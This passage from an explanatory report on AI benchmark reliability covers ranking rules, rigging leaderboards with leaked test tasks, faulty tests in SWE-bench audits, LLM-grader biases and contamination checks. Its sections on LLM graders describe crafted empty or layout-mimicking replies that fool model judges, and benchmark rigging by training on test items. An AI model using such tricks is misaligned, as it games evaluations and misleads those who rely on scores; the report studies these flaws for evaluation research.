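score = 100 × (tasks on which the patch is correct and at least as fast as the reference) / (all tasks)

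With 102 tasks, each success adds 0.98 points to the score. A correct patch that is slightly slower than the reference gets zero, the same as a patch that breaks the program.

SWE-fficiency gives credit for partial success. For each task i, it divides the speed-up from the agent's patch by the speed-up from the reference patch to get a ratio rᵢ. It then takes the harmonic mean over all N tasks, treating any ratio below 0.001 as 0.001:

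score = N / Σ [1 / max(rᵢ, 0.001)]

Eight submissions appear on both leaderboards, each a different model in the OpenHands harness. The last two columns of the table use SWE-fficiency's results. One ranks them by a version of the formula with a limited penalty, and the other counts the tasks on which the agent beat the reference.

| Model | GSO rank (score) | SWE-fficiency rank (score) | Rank with limited penalty | Tasks faster than the reference, of 498 |
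|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 (41.18) | 3 (0.1553) | 1 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 (27.45) | 4 (0.1482) | 2 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 (26.47) | 1 (0.2250) | 3 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 (18.63) | 7 (0.1024) | 4 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 (14.71) | 5 (0.1162) | 7 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 (9.80) | 6 (0.1056) | 6 | 185 |
| GPT-5 | 7 (6.86) | 2 (0.1571) | 5 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 (3.92) | 8 (0.0313) | 8 | 38 |

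Eight models form 28 pairs, and the two official rankings disagree about 9 of them. GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

The sum in SWE-fficiency's formula explains much of this. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent matches the reference's speed-up and 0.5 if it doubles it. No patch can lower the sum by more than 1 compared with matching the reference, but a task at the minimum ratio of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the reference on 497 tasks and hit the minimum on the remaining one would score 0.33, which is still well above the best real score in the table.

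The worst ten of the 498 tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum, depending on the submission. A single task accounts for a third of Claude Opus 4.5's sum, and matching the reference on that task would have raised the model's score from 0.225 to about 0.34. The scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are so close that one task on which Opus 4.6 ran at a fortieth of the reference's speed would be enough to explain their order.

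The effect of a failure on the score also depends on how much the reference patch speeds up the program. SWE-fficiency treats an incorrect patch as if the agent had left the program unchanged. A failed patch therefore adds 1.2 to the sum when the reference makes the program 1.2 times faster, and 500 when the reference makes it 500 times faster.

Chen and colleagues tried limiting the penalty by raising the minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5. Each task could then add at most 2 to the sum, so compared with matching the reference, an agent could lose about as much on a task as it could gain. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 pairs changed order. These are ranking inversions in the strict sense, because the agents' patches stayed the same. The new ranking differs from GSO's on only three pairs, all among Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.

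The researchers don't recommend 0.5 as the correct minimum, and they accept that a benchmark may reasonably punish severe slowdowns. If every task took the same time with the reference patch and a user ran them one after another, the harmonic mean would be the total time with the reference patches divided by the total time with the agent's patches. One extremely slow program would take up most of the user's running time. The official score is therefore a reasonable measure of total running time, but it is a poor guide to how often an agent writes a good patch. Claude Opus 4.5 ranks first on the official score and fifth on the number of tasks on which it beat the reference.

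### What remains when the rule is the same

The scoring formulas explain only part of the disagreement between the two benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues applied GSO's pass rate to both sets of results, the benchmarks disagreed on 6 pairs instead of 9, and the correlation between the rankings rose from 0.45 to 0.76. When they applied SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean to both, the disagreement grew to 11 pairs and the correlation fell to 0.24.

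The six remaining disagreements must come from differences in the tasks or in how the agents performed on them, including by chance. Some of the gaps are very small. For example, GPT-5.2 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on GSO by one task out of 102. The larger disagreement under the harmonic mean is to be expected, because the harmonic mean depends on a few very bad results, and two sets of tasks are unlikely to produce the same ones.

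### How many tasks a developer would have to rig

Aggregation rules also differ in how well they resist manipulation. Suppose a developer secretly trains a model on some of a benchmark's tasks so that it gets a perfect score on them. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of tasks that would put each model in first place this way. They did this for two leaderboards, BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models) and MMLU (57 subjects and 22 models). The table shows the median over all models.

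| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) | MMLU (57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 13 | 16 |
| Median | 12 | 23 |
| Pairwise majority | 12 | 29 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

When a ranking uses the arithmetic mean, a developer can raise a model's score most on the tasks with the most room for improvement. A model that trails the leader by an average of 10 points over 24 tasks needs 240 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 40 on four of those tasks, raising all four scores to 100 would close the gap.

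Large gains on a few tasks help a model less under mean win rate. Suppose a typical model beats half of the others on every task and the leader beats 95% of them. The typical model trails by an average of 45 percentage points. Coming first on a task raises its win rate there by only 50 points, however much its score improves, so it would have to come first on 22 of the 24 tasks to catch the leader.

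Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half of the tasks can't lose to any rival on more than half, so 12 tasks are always enough on BIG-Bench Hard and 29 on MMLU. The typical model needed that many on both benchmarks.

The calculation assumes that training raises the score on each chosen task to 100%, leaves the model's other scores unchanged and has no effect on rival models. It also assumes that every task takes the same effort to train on. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions favour the developer, because training on leaked test data may improve scores only partly and may make the model worse at other tasks.

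Strong models that could reach first place with a little cheating are more likely to benefit from it than the typical model, and the rules differ less for them. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on five tasks or fewer would be enough to put 0.98% of models first under the arithmetic mean, 0.49% under mean win rate and 0.33% under pairwise majority. By this measure, pairwise majority is at least as hard to manipulate as mean win rate.

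The researchers also proved that finding the smallest set of tasks under mean win rate is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, because ordinary optimisation software found the exact answer for both leaderboards.

Resistance to manipulation is only one consideration in choosing a ranking rule. HELM originally adopted mean win rate because its tests used metrics with different scales. In 2025 its new benchmark, HELM Capabilities, used the mean score instead, because win rates depend on which models are in the comparison and can change with tiny differences in score. The mean score avoids both problems, but it is easier to rig if a developer can make very large gains on a few tasks.

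### Rankings that barely move

Some rankings hardly change when the scores are combined differently. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 800 financial tasks that required outside tools. Their overall score is the mean of nine metrics, such as choosing the right tools, avoiding repeated steps and giving a correct answer. They recalculated the ranking leaving out one metric at a time, with different weights for groups of metrics, and with the median instead of the mean. No change reversed the order of more than one of the 78 pairs of models, and the same three models always made up the top three.

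Claude Opus 4.6 came first on six of the nine metrics, so its overall lead did not depend on any one of them. The top models also tended to do well on the same metrics, so changing the weights had less effect on the ranking.

Some scoring rules would still change this ranking. Qwen-3.5-9B came last overall but had perfect scores for efficiency and for avoiding repetition because it hardly used the tools, so a ranking based only on those two metrics would put it first. The result therefore supports the overall ranking under moderate changes in weight, and shows why a metric that rewards doing nothing should not have too much weight.

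Two smaller comparisons also found fairly stable rankings. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that average accuracy and average rank gave similar results, with EngGPT2 clearly ahead of the other Italian models on both. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) tested whether eight models would switch from reporting expert opinion to giving their own view when asked. This is a tendency rather than a capability, but measuring it involves the same problem of combining several metrics. The same four models led under every set of weights they tried. However, two of the metrics alone put Gemma-3-27B first instead of DeepSeek-V3.2, and Liu and Ren decline to name a winner.

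### When to expect an inversion

If one model beats another on every task, all six rules rank it higher, as long as the scores are positive. An inversion requires each model to win at least one task. It is most likely when two models are close overall but good at different things, or when a benchmark combines quality with speed or cost. It is also likely when one of the rules lets a few extreme results dominate, as SWE-fficiency's does. When models keep roughly the same order on most tasks and the gaps between them are large, the choice of rule has little effect on the ranking.

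If testers publish the results on each task, readers can check how much the ranking depends on the rule. For two models, they can calculate how far the weights would have to change to reverse the order. In the opening example, the first task's weight would have to fall from a third to below a seventh, so A's lead on the arithmetic mean is fairly secure. Testers can measure diversity and sensitivity for a whole leaderboard with *BenchBench* (2024), a Python package from Social Foundations of Computation based on Zhang and Hardt's work.

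As with scoring rules, testers should announce the main rule for combining results in advance and choose it to suit how the ranking will be used. An arithmetic mean with suitable weights is a good choice when points are comparable across tasks and strength on one task can make up for weakness on another. A rule that gives more weight to the worst results is better if a single bad failure would do serious harm.

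Sometimes the results don't justify a full ranking. *Beyond Arrow* suggests first checking whether pairwise majority gives a consistent order. If it doesn't, testers can look for a model that beats every other model. If there isn't one, they can publish the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning problems, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a model that beat all the others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist was smaller than the full set of models.

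## Faulty tasks and faulty graders

The fourth premise is that the tasks are sound and the grader judges answers correctly. It fails when overly strict tests or unstated requirements lower scores, or when lax tests raise them. A wrong answer key can do both, because it denies credit for the right answer and gives credit for the wrong answer in the key.

Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, measured how often the tests of a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, make each kind of error. It took 30 tasks at random, ran 10 model set-ups three times on each, and had another model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones. If those rates applied to every system, one that truly solved a share t of the tasks would get

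score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

A system that solved 10% of the tasks would score about 15%, and one that solved 90% would score about 69%, so the same faults would shrink the gap between them from 80 points to 54. They would not change the order, because the score still rises with the share of tasks solved. The order could change only if the grader made mistakes more often with one system than with another.

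### Why a few faulty items matter most near the top

Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's items have a wrong answer in the key and that every model fails them. A model that gets a fraction e of the other items wrong has a measured error rate of 0.05 + 0.95e.

| Error rate on sound items | Measured error rate | Share of failures due to faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 43.0% | 12% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 34% |
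| 4% | 8.8% | 57% |
| 2% | 6.9% | 72% |

The faults account for most of the strongest model's failures but few of the weakest model's. If a developer halved the strongest model's true error rate from 4% to 2%, its score would rise by only 1.9 points.

Real benchmarks show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected a group of established benchmarks, and the average number of model errors often fell by more than half. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, about 75% of the errors had been on badly written or mislabelled questions. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers a task in which a system chooses the meaning of a word in a sentence. The leading systems are within a point of each other, so a few per cent of wrong labels can determine their order. After reviewers changed 211 labels, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers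 and lost 5.

Wrong labels can also change how models rank. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about what a picture contains. When *RePOPE* (2025) corrected POPE's labels, some of the top-scoring models dropped to the bottom. The errors were unevenly split between the "yes" and "no" labels, so the effect on a model's score depended on how often it answered yes.

Faulty items are especially common in benchmarks that keep only the items models fail, such as ImageNet-Hard, because a wrong answer key makes an easy item look hard. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that, in the half of ImageNet-Hard that comes from ImageNet, 51% of the best model's errors were on images whose accepted answers were all wrong. Accepting additional labels raised that model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%, but this method still gave credit for the wrong original labels. A second correction method raised the score by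 only 1 point. The models' ranking also stayed close to the original, with a correlation of 0.90.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the benchmark, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks it audited.

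In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of how the original fix was written. One such task comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user reported that its diagram generator ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name. The user's report never mentions the name, so a patch that reads type hints correctly but calls its function something else fails before any test of its behaviour can run.

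In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task did not request. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes one problem with a function, but the original pull request fixed three, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% figure refers to 82 of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, which is about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model failed, where overly strict tests should be most common. It did not check the other 362 tasks in this audit, so the 16% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5–10%. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models read every task and flagged the 23% that both rated too strict. Their criterion is broad because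 it counts a task if at least one reasonable fix would fail, even if most models write one that passes.

It also matters that OpenAI did the audit, because it had helped create the benchmark, competes on it, and chose the tasks based on its own model's failures. Auditing failures is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but less so for tests that are too lax, which mostly show up among the passes. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. Aggarwal and Hu cite a study called SWE-ABS in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 submissions changed rank.

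Aggarwal and Hu tested the opposite correction. They had a model loosen any test requirement that the issue did not specify, then checked that the unrepaired code still failed the new tests and the human fix passed them. Of 2,186 patches that had failed on the flagged tasks, 61% passed the loosened tests. If all of these patches were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks and 28 would change rank, with no change to the patches themselves.

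The true gain is probably smaller than 33 to 60 tasks, because looser tests also let wrong patches through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither grader had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case. Still, the gap between 61% and 29% is good evidence that many of the flagged tests reject correct work.

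### How exposure helps on faulty tasks

A model trained on the original fix may have learned requirements that the task description leaves out. The tests for one Django task need a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1 and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

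Exposure to a sound task raises a model's score only if the model could not have solved the task anyway. When a task has an unstated requirement, even a capable model usually fails without exposure, while an exposed model can pass. Differences in scores on these faulty tasks therefore reflect what the models have seen. As models come to solve nearly all the sound tasks, exposure to the faulty ones accounts for a growing share of the difference between their overall scores.

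OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. These tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Exposure may not explain all 31, since a model can sometimes guess a name or infer it from the surrounding code. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the missing details from the issue alone, then again with the repository, which would help separate memory from inference.

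To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change when given little more than the task's identifier.

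The probes are strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the tasks. They don't show how many tasks each model had seen or how many points it gained as a result. OpenAI concludes that rising scores increasingly reflect exposure to the tasks. That is plausible for the last few points at the top, where faulty tasks make up much of what is still unsolved, but it applies much less to the earlier rise.

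### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had built from longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July OpenAI published an audit of that benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for two separate reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

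Besides strict tests and missing requirements, the reviewers found tests that checked too little and descriptions that misled the model. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description specified one space and the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

Models can pass some of the broken tasks. These make up 30% of the benchmark, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, whether through lax tests, lucky guesses or knowledge of the fix. The broken tasks could have contributed at most 30 points of the 57-point rise, so at least 27 points came from tasks that OpenAI did not count as broken.

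OpenAI had a commercial interest in this audit as well. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the company published the results in the week it released GPT-5.6 Sol. Its previous model, GPT-5.5, had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in June because some models were copying fixes from the projects' histories. The change lifted OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 from 65 to 76 points on the index, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

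But auditors with different interests also found many faults. Aggarwal and Hu's two graders flagged 35% of the tasks. Scale AI then revised its own benchmark with the company Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. The table groups these tasks by their main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Usual effect on scores |
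|---|---|---|---|
| Grading software or computer set-up | 228 | 19 | Lowers |
| Requirement not stated | 119 | 22 | Lowers |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | Raises |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Raises |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The total is 66% of the benchmark, but this doesn't mean that 66% of the tasks were unfair. In 223 cases the engineers changed only the grading files, for instance to stop the software from running tests unrelated to the task.

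Some of these repairs changed the grade given to the same patch. In 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.3, the old grader could not install its hidden tests because the agent had edited a file that the tests also needed to change. The new grader restores that file first. Other repairs changed the instructions. One task involved listing the applications on a Mac, and the tests required the name "Sample" where the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". No system had solved the task before the repair added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending, and all five that tried it afterward solved it.

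On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%, a difference of two tasks. Dan and colleagues say that such small gaps at the top are not differences in capability. The benchmark still separates weaker systems, the lowest of which scores 87.2%. The high scores can't all be credited to fairer grading, because stating a hidden requirement makes a task fairer but can also make it easier, since the agent no longer has to work out what the software needs.

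### Models as graders

Many benchmarks use a language model to grade essays, advice and other open-ended work that no answer key can cover. To measure the biases of such graders, Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of equally good answers that differed in one respect, so an unbiased grader would call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for one side minus the share for the other, and runs from −1 to 1.

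Position, which earlier studies had stressed, now made almost no difference (scores of 0.04 or less). Llama 3.3 favoured longer answers (0.44), GPT-4o was nearly neutral on length, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers (−0.12). Formatting had the largest effect, with four of the five graders preferring answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose (0.40 to 0.76). On a sample of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while those four graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A developer could therefore raise a model's score by training it to use more bullet points.

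The best remedy in the study was to ask the grader twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and record a tie if the two verdicts differed. The grader also had to score set criteria and reason step by step before each verdict. This raised agreement with human judgements by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made no significant difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o. Even the best combination agreed with people only 71% of the time, and newer graders may have different biases.

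Graders may also favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a certain test. On coding problems, eight of 12 graders were significantly more likely to pass a failed criterion when the answer was their own than when it came from an unrelated model. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so, but it judged 97% of all the criteria correctly and rarely made such mistakes with other models' answers, so the ratio overstates the problem. One possible reason for the bias is that a model that misunderstands a problem when solving it will misunderstand it again when grading.

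On HealthBench, where many criteria require judgement, graders' preference for their own answers changed scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 rated itself about 4 points higher than a panel of five models did, although Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more strictly than those of other models. In a separate test on following instructions, a majority vote among models from five families reduced this preference but did not remove it. When a model grades both itself and its competitors, its own score is the most suspect.

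A model grader can give high scores to meaningless answers written to exploit it. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, wrote a program that gave the same meaningless reply to every question and tested it on three benchmarks graded by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model. Replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time. The successful reply imitated the layout of the grader's instructions, so GPT-4 misidentified the text it was supposed to judge. The result is not evidence that any developer on the leaderboard had cheated.

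The trick relied partly on GPT-4's bias toward whichever answer came first, which Soumik found to be negligible in later models. Later graders are also harder to fool with empty replies. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had graders compare replies such as a single colon or the word "Solution" with the correct answer. On one set of questions, the most effective reply fooled Llama 3 70B 80% of the time, GPT-4o 29%, Claude 4 Sonnet 4% and OpenAI's o1 3%. On another set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 11% of the time. The researchers then trained a small grader on 20,000 extra examples of empty openings marked as wrong, and it accepted none of the replies on the first set.

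### Finding faults and reporting them

Expert review is necessary but can miss many faults. Three experts had screened each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release. Some faults become visible only when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. In the revision of SWE-Bench Pro, studying failed runs flagged 39 tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed.

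Dan and colleagues checked repaired instructions more strictly. They accepted a repair only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, wrote a solution from the new text that passed the hidden tests. This directly tests whether the instructions are sufficient, though one engineer's solution can't show that every correct solution would pass. It is also slow, and the review took 23 engineers 404 hours in total.

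Audits by language models are far cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks cost under $15. On another benchmark, its method found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Wang, Bianchi and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13% in mathematics to 42% in safety and alignment.

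Such figures count what the auditor flagged, and some of the flags are wrong. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently fixed 21 faults, and Wang and colleagues' system found 14 of them. Only 58% of the system's findings on those tasks matched the maintainers' list, though the list was incomplete. Counting only the tasks that two auditors both flag reduces false flags. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly flagged 18% of sound tasks, but only 4% were flagged by both it and Claude Opus 5.5.

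Statistical methods can also flag faulty items before anyone reads them. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together. An item that strong models fail and weak ones pass is suspicious. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found that 81% of the items flagged by such a method were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. Land also warns that benchmark makers often reuse items from older benchmarks and copy their errors. All these methods are good for deciding which items people should check, but none is accurate enough to justify deleting items without that check.

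Once reviewers identify the faulty tasks, testers can report a second score that excludes them. Suppose that two models each solve 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but the first solves none of the 82 faulty tasks that OpenAI found and the second solves 30. Both models score 80% on the full benchmark, but on the remaining 418 tasks the first scores 95.7% and the second 88.5%. The second model's success on the faulty tasks would be a reason to check for exposure.

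Scores on a cleaned subset can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, but part of such a gain may come from removing tasks that were hard for legitimate reasons. If a developer reviews only the tasks that its own model failed, every task it removes improves that model's score. A fairer audit would also sample tasks that the model passed and tasks that rival models failed.

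Readers can judge such choices only if the auditor publishes them. Ganhotra proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also give the score on any cleaner subset. OpenAI's two audits don't meet this standard. The company published its overall findings but not the labels for each task, so outsiders can't recalculate anyone's score.

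Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but disclosed nothing about how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Private tasks are less likely to leak into training data, but outsiders cannot check them for faulty tests. A developer could keep the tasks secret and still publish its review method, the share of tasks that reviewers rejected and their reasons. Ideally, an outside auditor would confirm this information.

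## Test questions in the training data, and training for the test

The fifth premise is that neither model was trained on the test items or their answers. If one was, its score may overstate how well it would do on new items. This problem, called contamination, is hard to measure because most developers keep their training data secret. Developers also commonly train models for the type of task in a benchmark without using its items, which doesn't violate the premise but can raise scores just as much.

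### One question and four kinds of training

In one GSM8K question, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the model has to work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624). Training could make a correct answer more likely in four ways.

| | What the model trains on | Better on fresh word problems? | Better in other formats? |
|---|---|---|---|
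| Verbatim contamination | The same question with the answer 624 | No | No |
| Reworded contamination | A question about a manager who sends two clients a three-page report twice a week | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Training on the test task | Thousands of other word problems, with solutions laid out as in GSM8K | Yes | Only if it learned more than the layout |
| Learning the skill | Any material that teaches it when to multiply | Yes | Yes |

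Verbatim contamination, reworded contamination, training on the test task and learning the skill all change the model's weights, so only performance on new questions and real tasks can tell them apart. Verbatim contamination leaves capability unchanged, because memorizing the answer 624 doesn't help a model if James starts writing to a third friend. Learning the skill raises capability, and the model would also be better at helping someone estimate how much paper an office uses. Reworded contamination and training on the test task are harder to classify, because their effect on capability depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the benchmark.

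### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to compare the training data with the test. Developers have mostly looked for shared strings of text. OpenAI searched for matching runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. These searches catch exact copies of the question about James but not the question about the manager.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded benchmark items in the training data of Olmo 3, which is public. They converted each text in a 1% sample of the pretraining data, and in all the data from later stages of training, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then took the closest matches to each benchmark item and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example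 would be enough to solve the benchmark item.

By this standard, the training data contained a duplicate of every problem in MBPP (a set of basic Python exercises) and of 76% of a harder set of problems from the contest site Codeforces. The best published filter tested removed 6.5% of the Codeforces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.9% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

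The MBPP figure is less alarming than it looks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is an ordinary function that does this. Any large collection of Python code will include such a function, and having written one before would not invalidate a programmer's test result. Still, a high score on such problems is weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar ones.

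The search also found that the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team reported scores. The team has since fixed the error.

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves, whether the duplicates were exact or reworded. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on questions the model had not seen, so it must have learned something about how to solve MuSR problems. On MBPP, a coding benchmark, exact duplicates added 17 points on the half the model had seen and 9 on the other.

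The researchers call the improvement shallow because scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise. They acknowledge, however, that these benchmarks were poor comparisons. For MuSR, they used detective puzzles on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, when guessing would give about 24%. For ZebraLogic, they used science questions. A modest improvement in general reasoning might not have shown up on either set of questions.

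They estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are natural duplicates of test items. When they added reworded MuSR items to the training data at that rate, scores on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and in two more recent models, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. But they had found no duplicates of MuSR items in Olmo 3's data, so the experiment shows how much exposure at that rate could raise scores but doesn't estimate its effect on any published score.

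Some developers now check their own training data for reworded test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. This is manageable for a small training set but harder for pretraining data. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end GPUs to embed 260 gigabytes of text, only a hundredth of the pretraining data.

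### Twin tests and recall probes

Outsiders who can't see a model's training data can write a new test to match the old one. A model that has learned the old items rather than the skill should do worse on the new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models. The researchers discarded problems on which a second person got a different answer, problems that failed a further audit, and some with large answers, to bring the set's numbers down. The remaining 1,205 problems form GSM1k.

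A twin test is useful only if it closely matches the original, and three checks suggest that GSM1k matches GSM8K. When 19 people who had not written any of the problems tried to pick the one GSM1k problem out of a set of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. Other people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

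Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems in GSM1k than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy, for example, fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

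The leading models may have done well because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

They also ran a recall probe, which checks whether a model can reproduce a test item or finds its exact wording unusually probable. OpenAI did the former when it questioned models about SWE-bench fixes. Zhang and colleagues did the latter by calculating, for each GSM8K item,

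(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

p is the probability the model assigns to each token xᵢ given the tokens before it, and c is the number of characters in the item. Dividing by c allows comparisons between short and long items, and between models that split text into tokens differently. A result closer to zero means the wording is more familiar to the model.

Models that were more familiar with GSM8K tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The base version of Mixtral-8x22b was the least familiar with the items of any model and its instruction-tuned version was the most familiar, yet the two had similar drops. Math-Shepherd, a model tuned for mathematics, had one of the largest drops despite fairly low familiarity. The researchers suspect that it learned GSM8K's reasoning steps indirectly, from another model that had scored its work during training. The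 Llemma models had high familiarity but hardly any drop.

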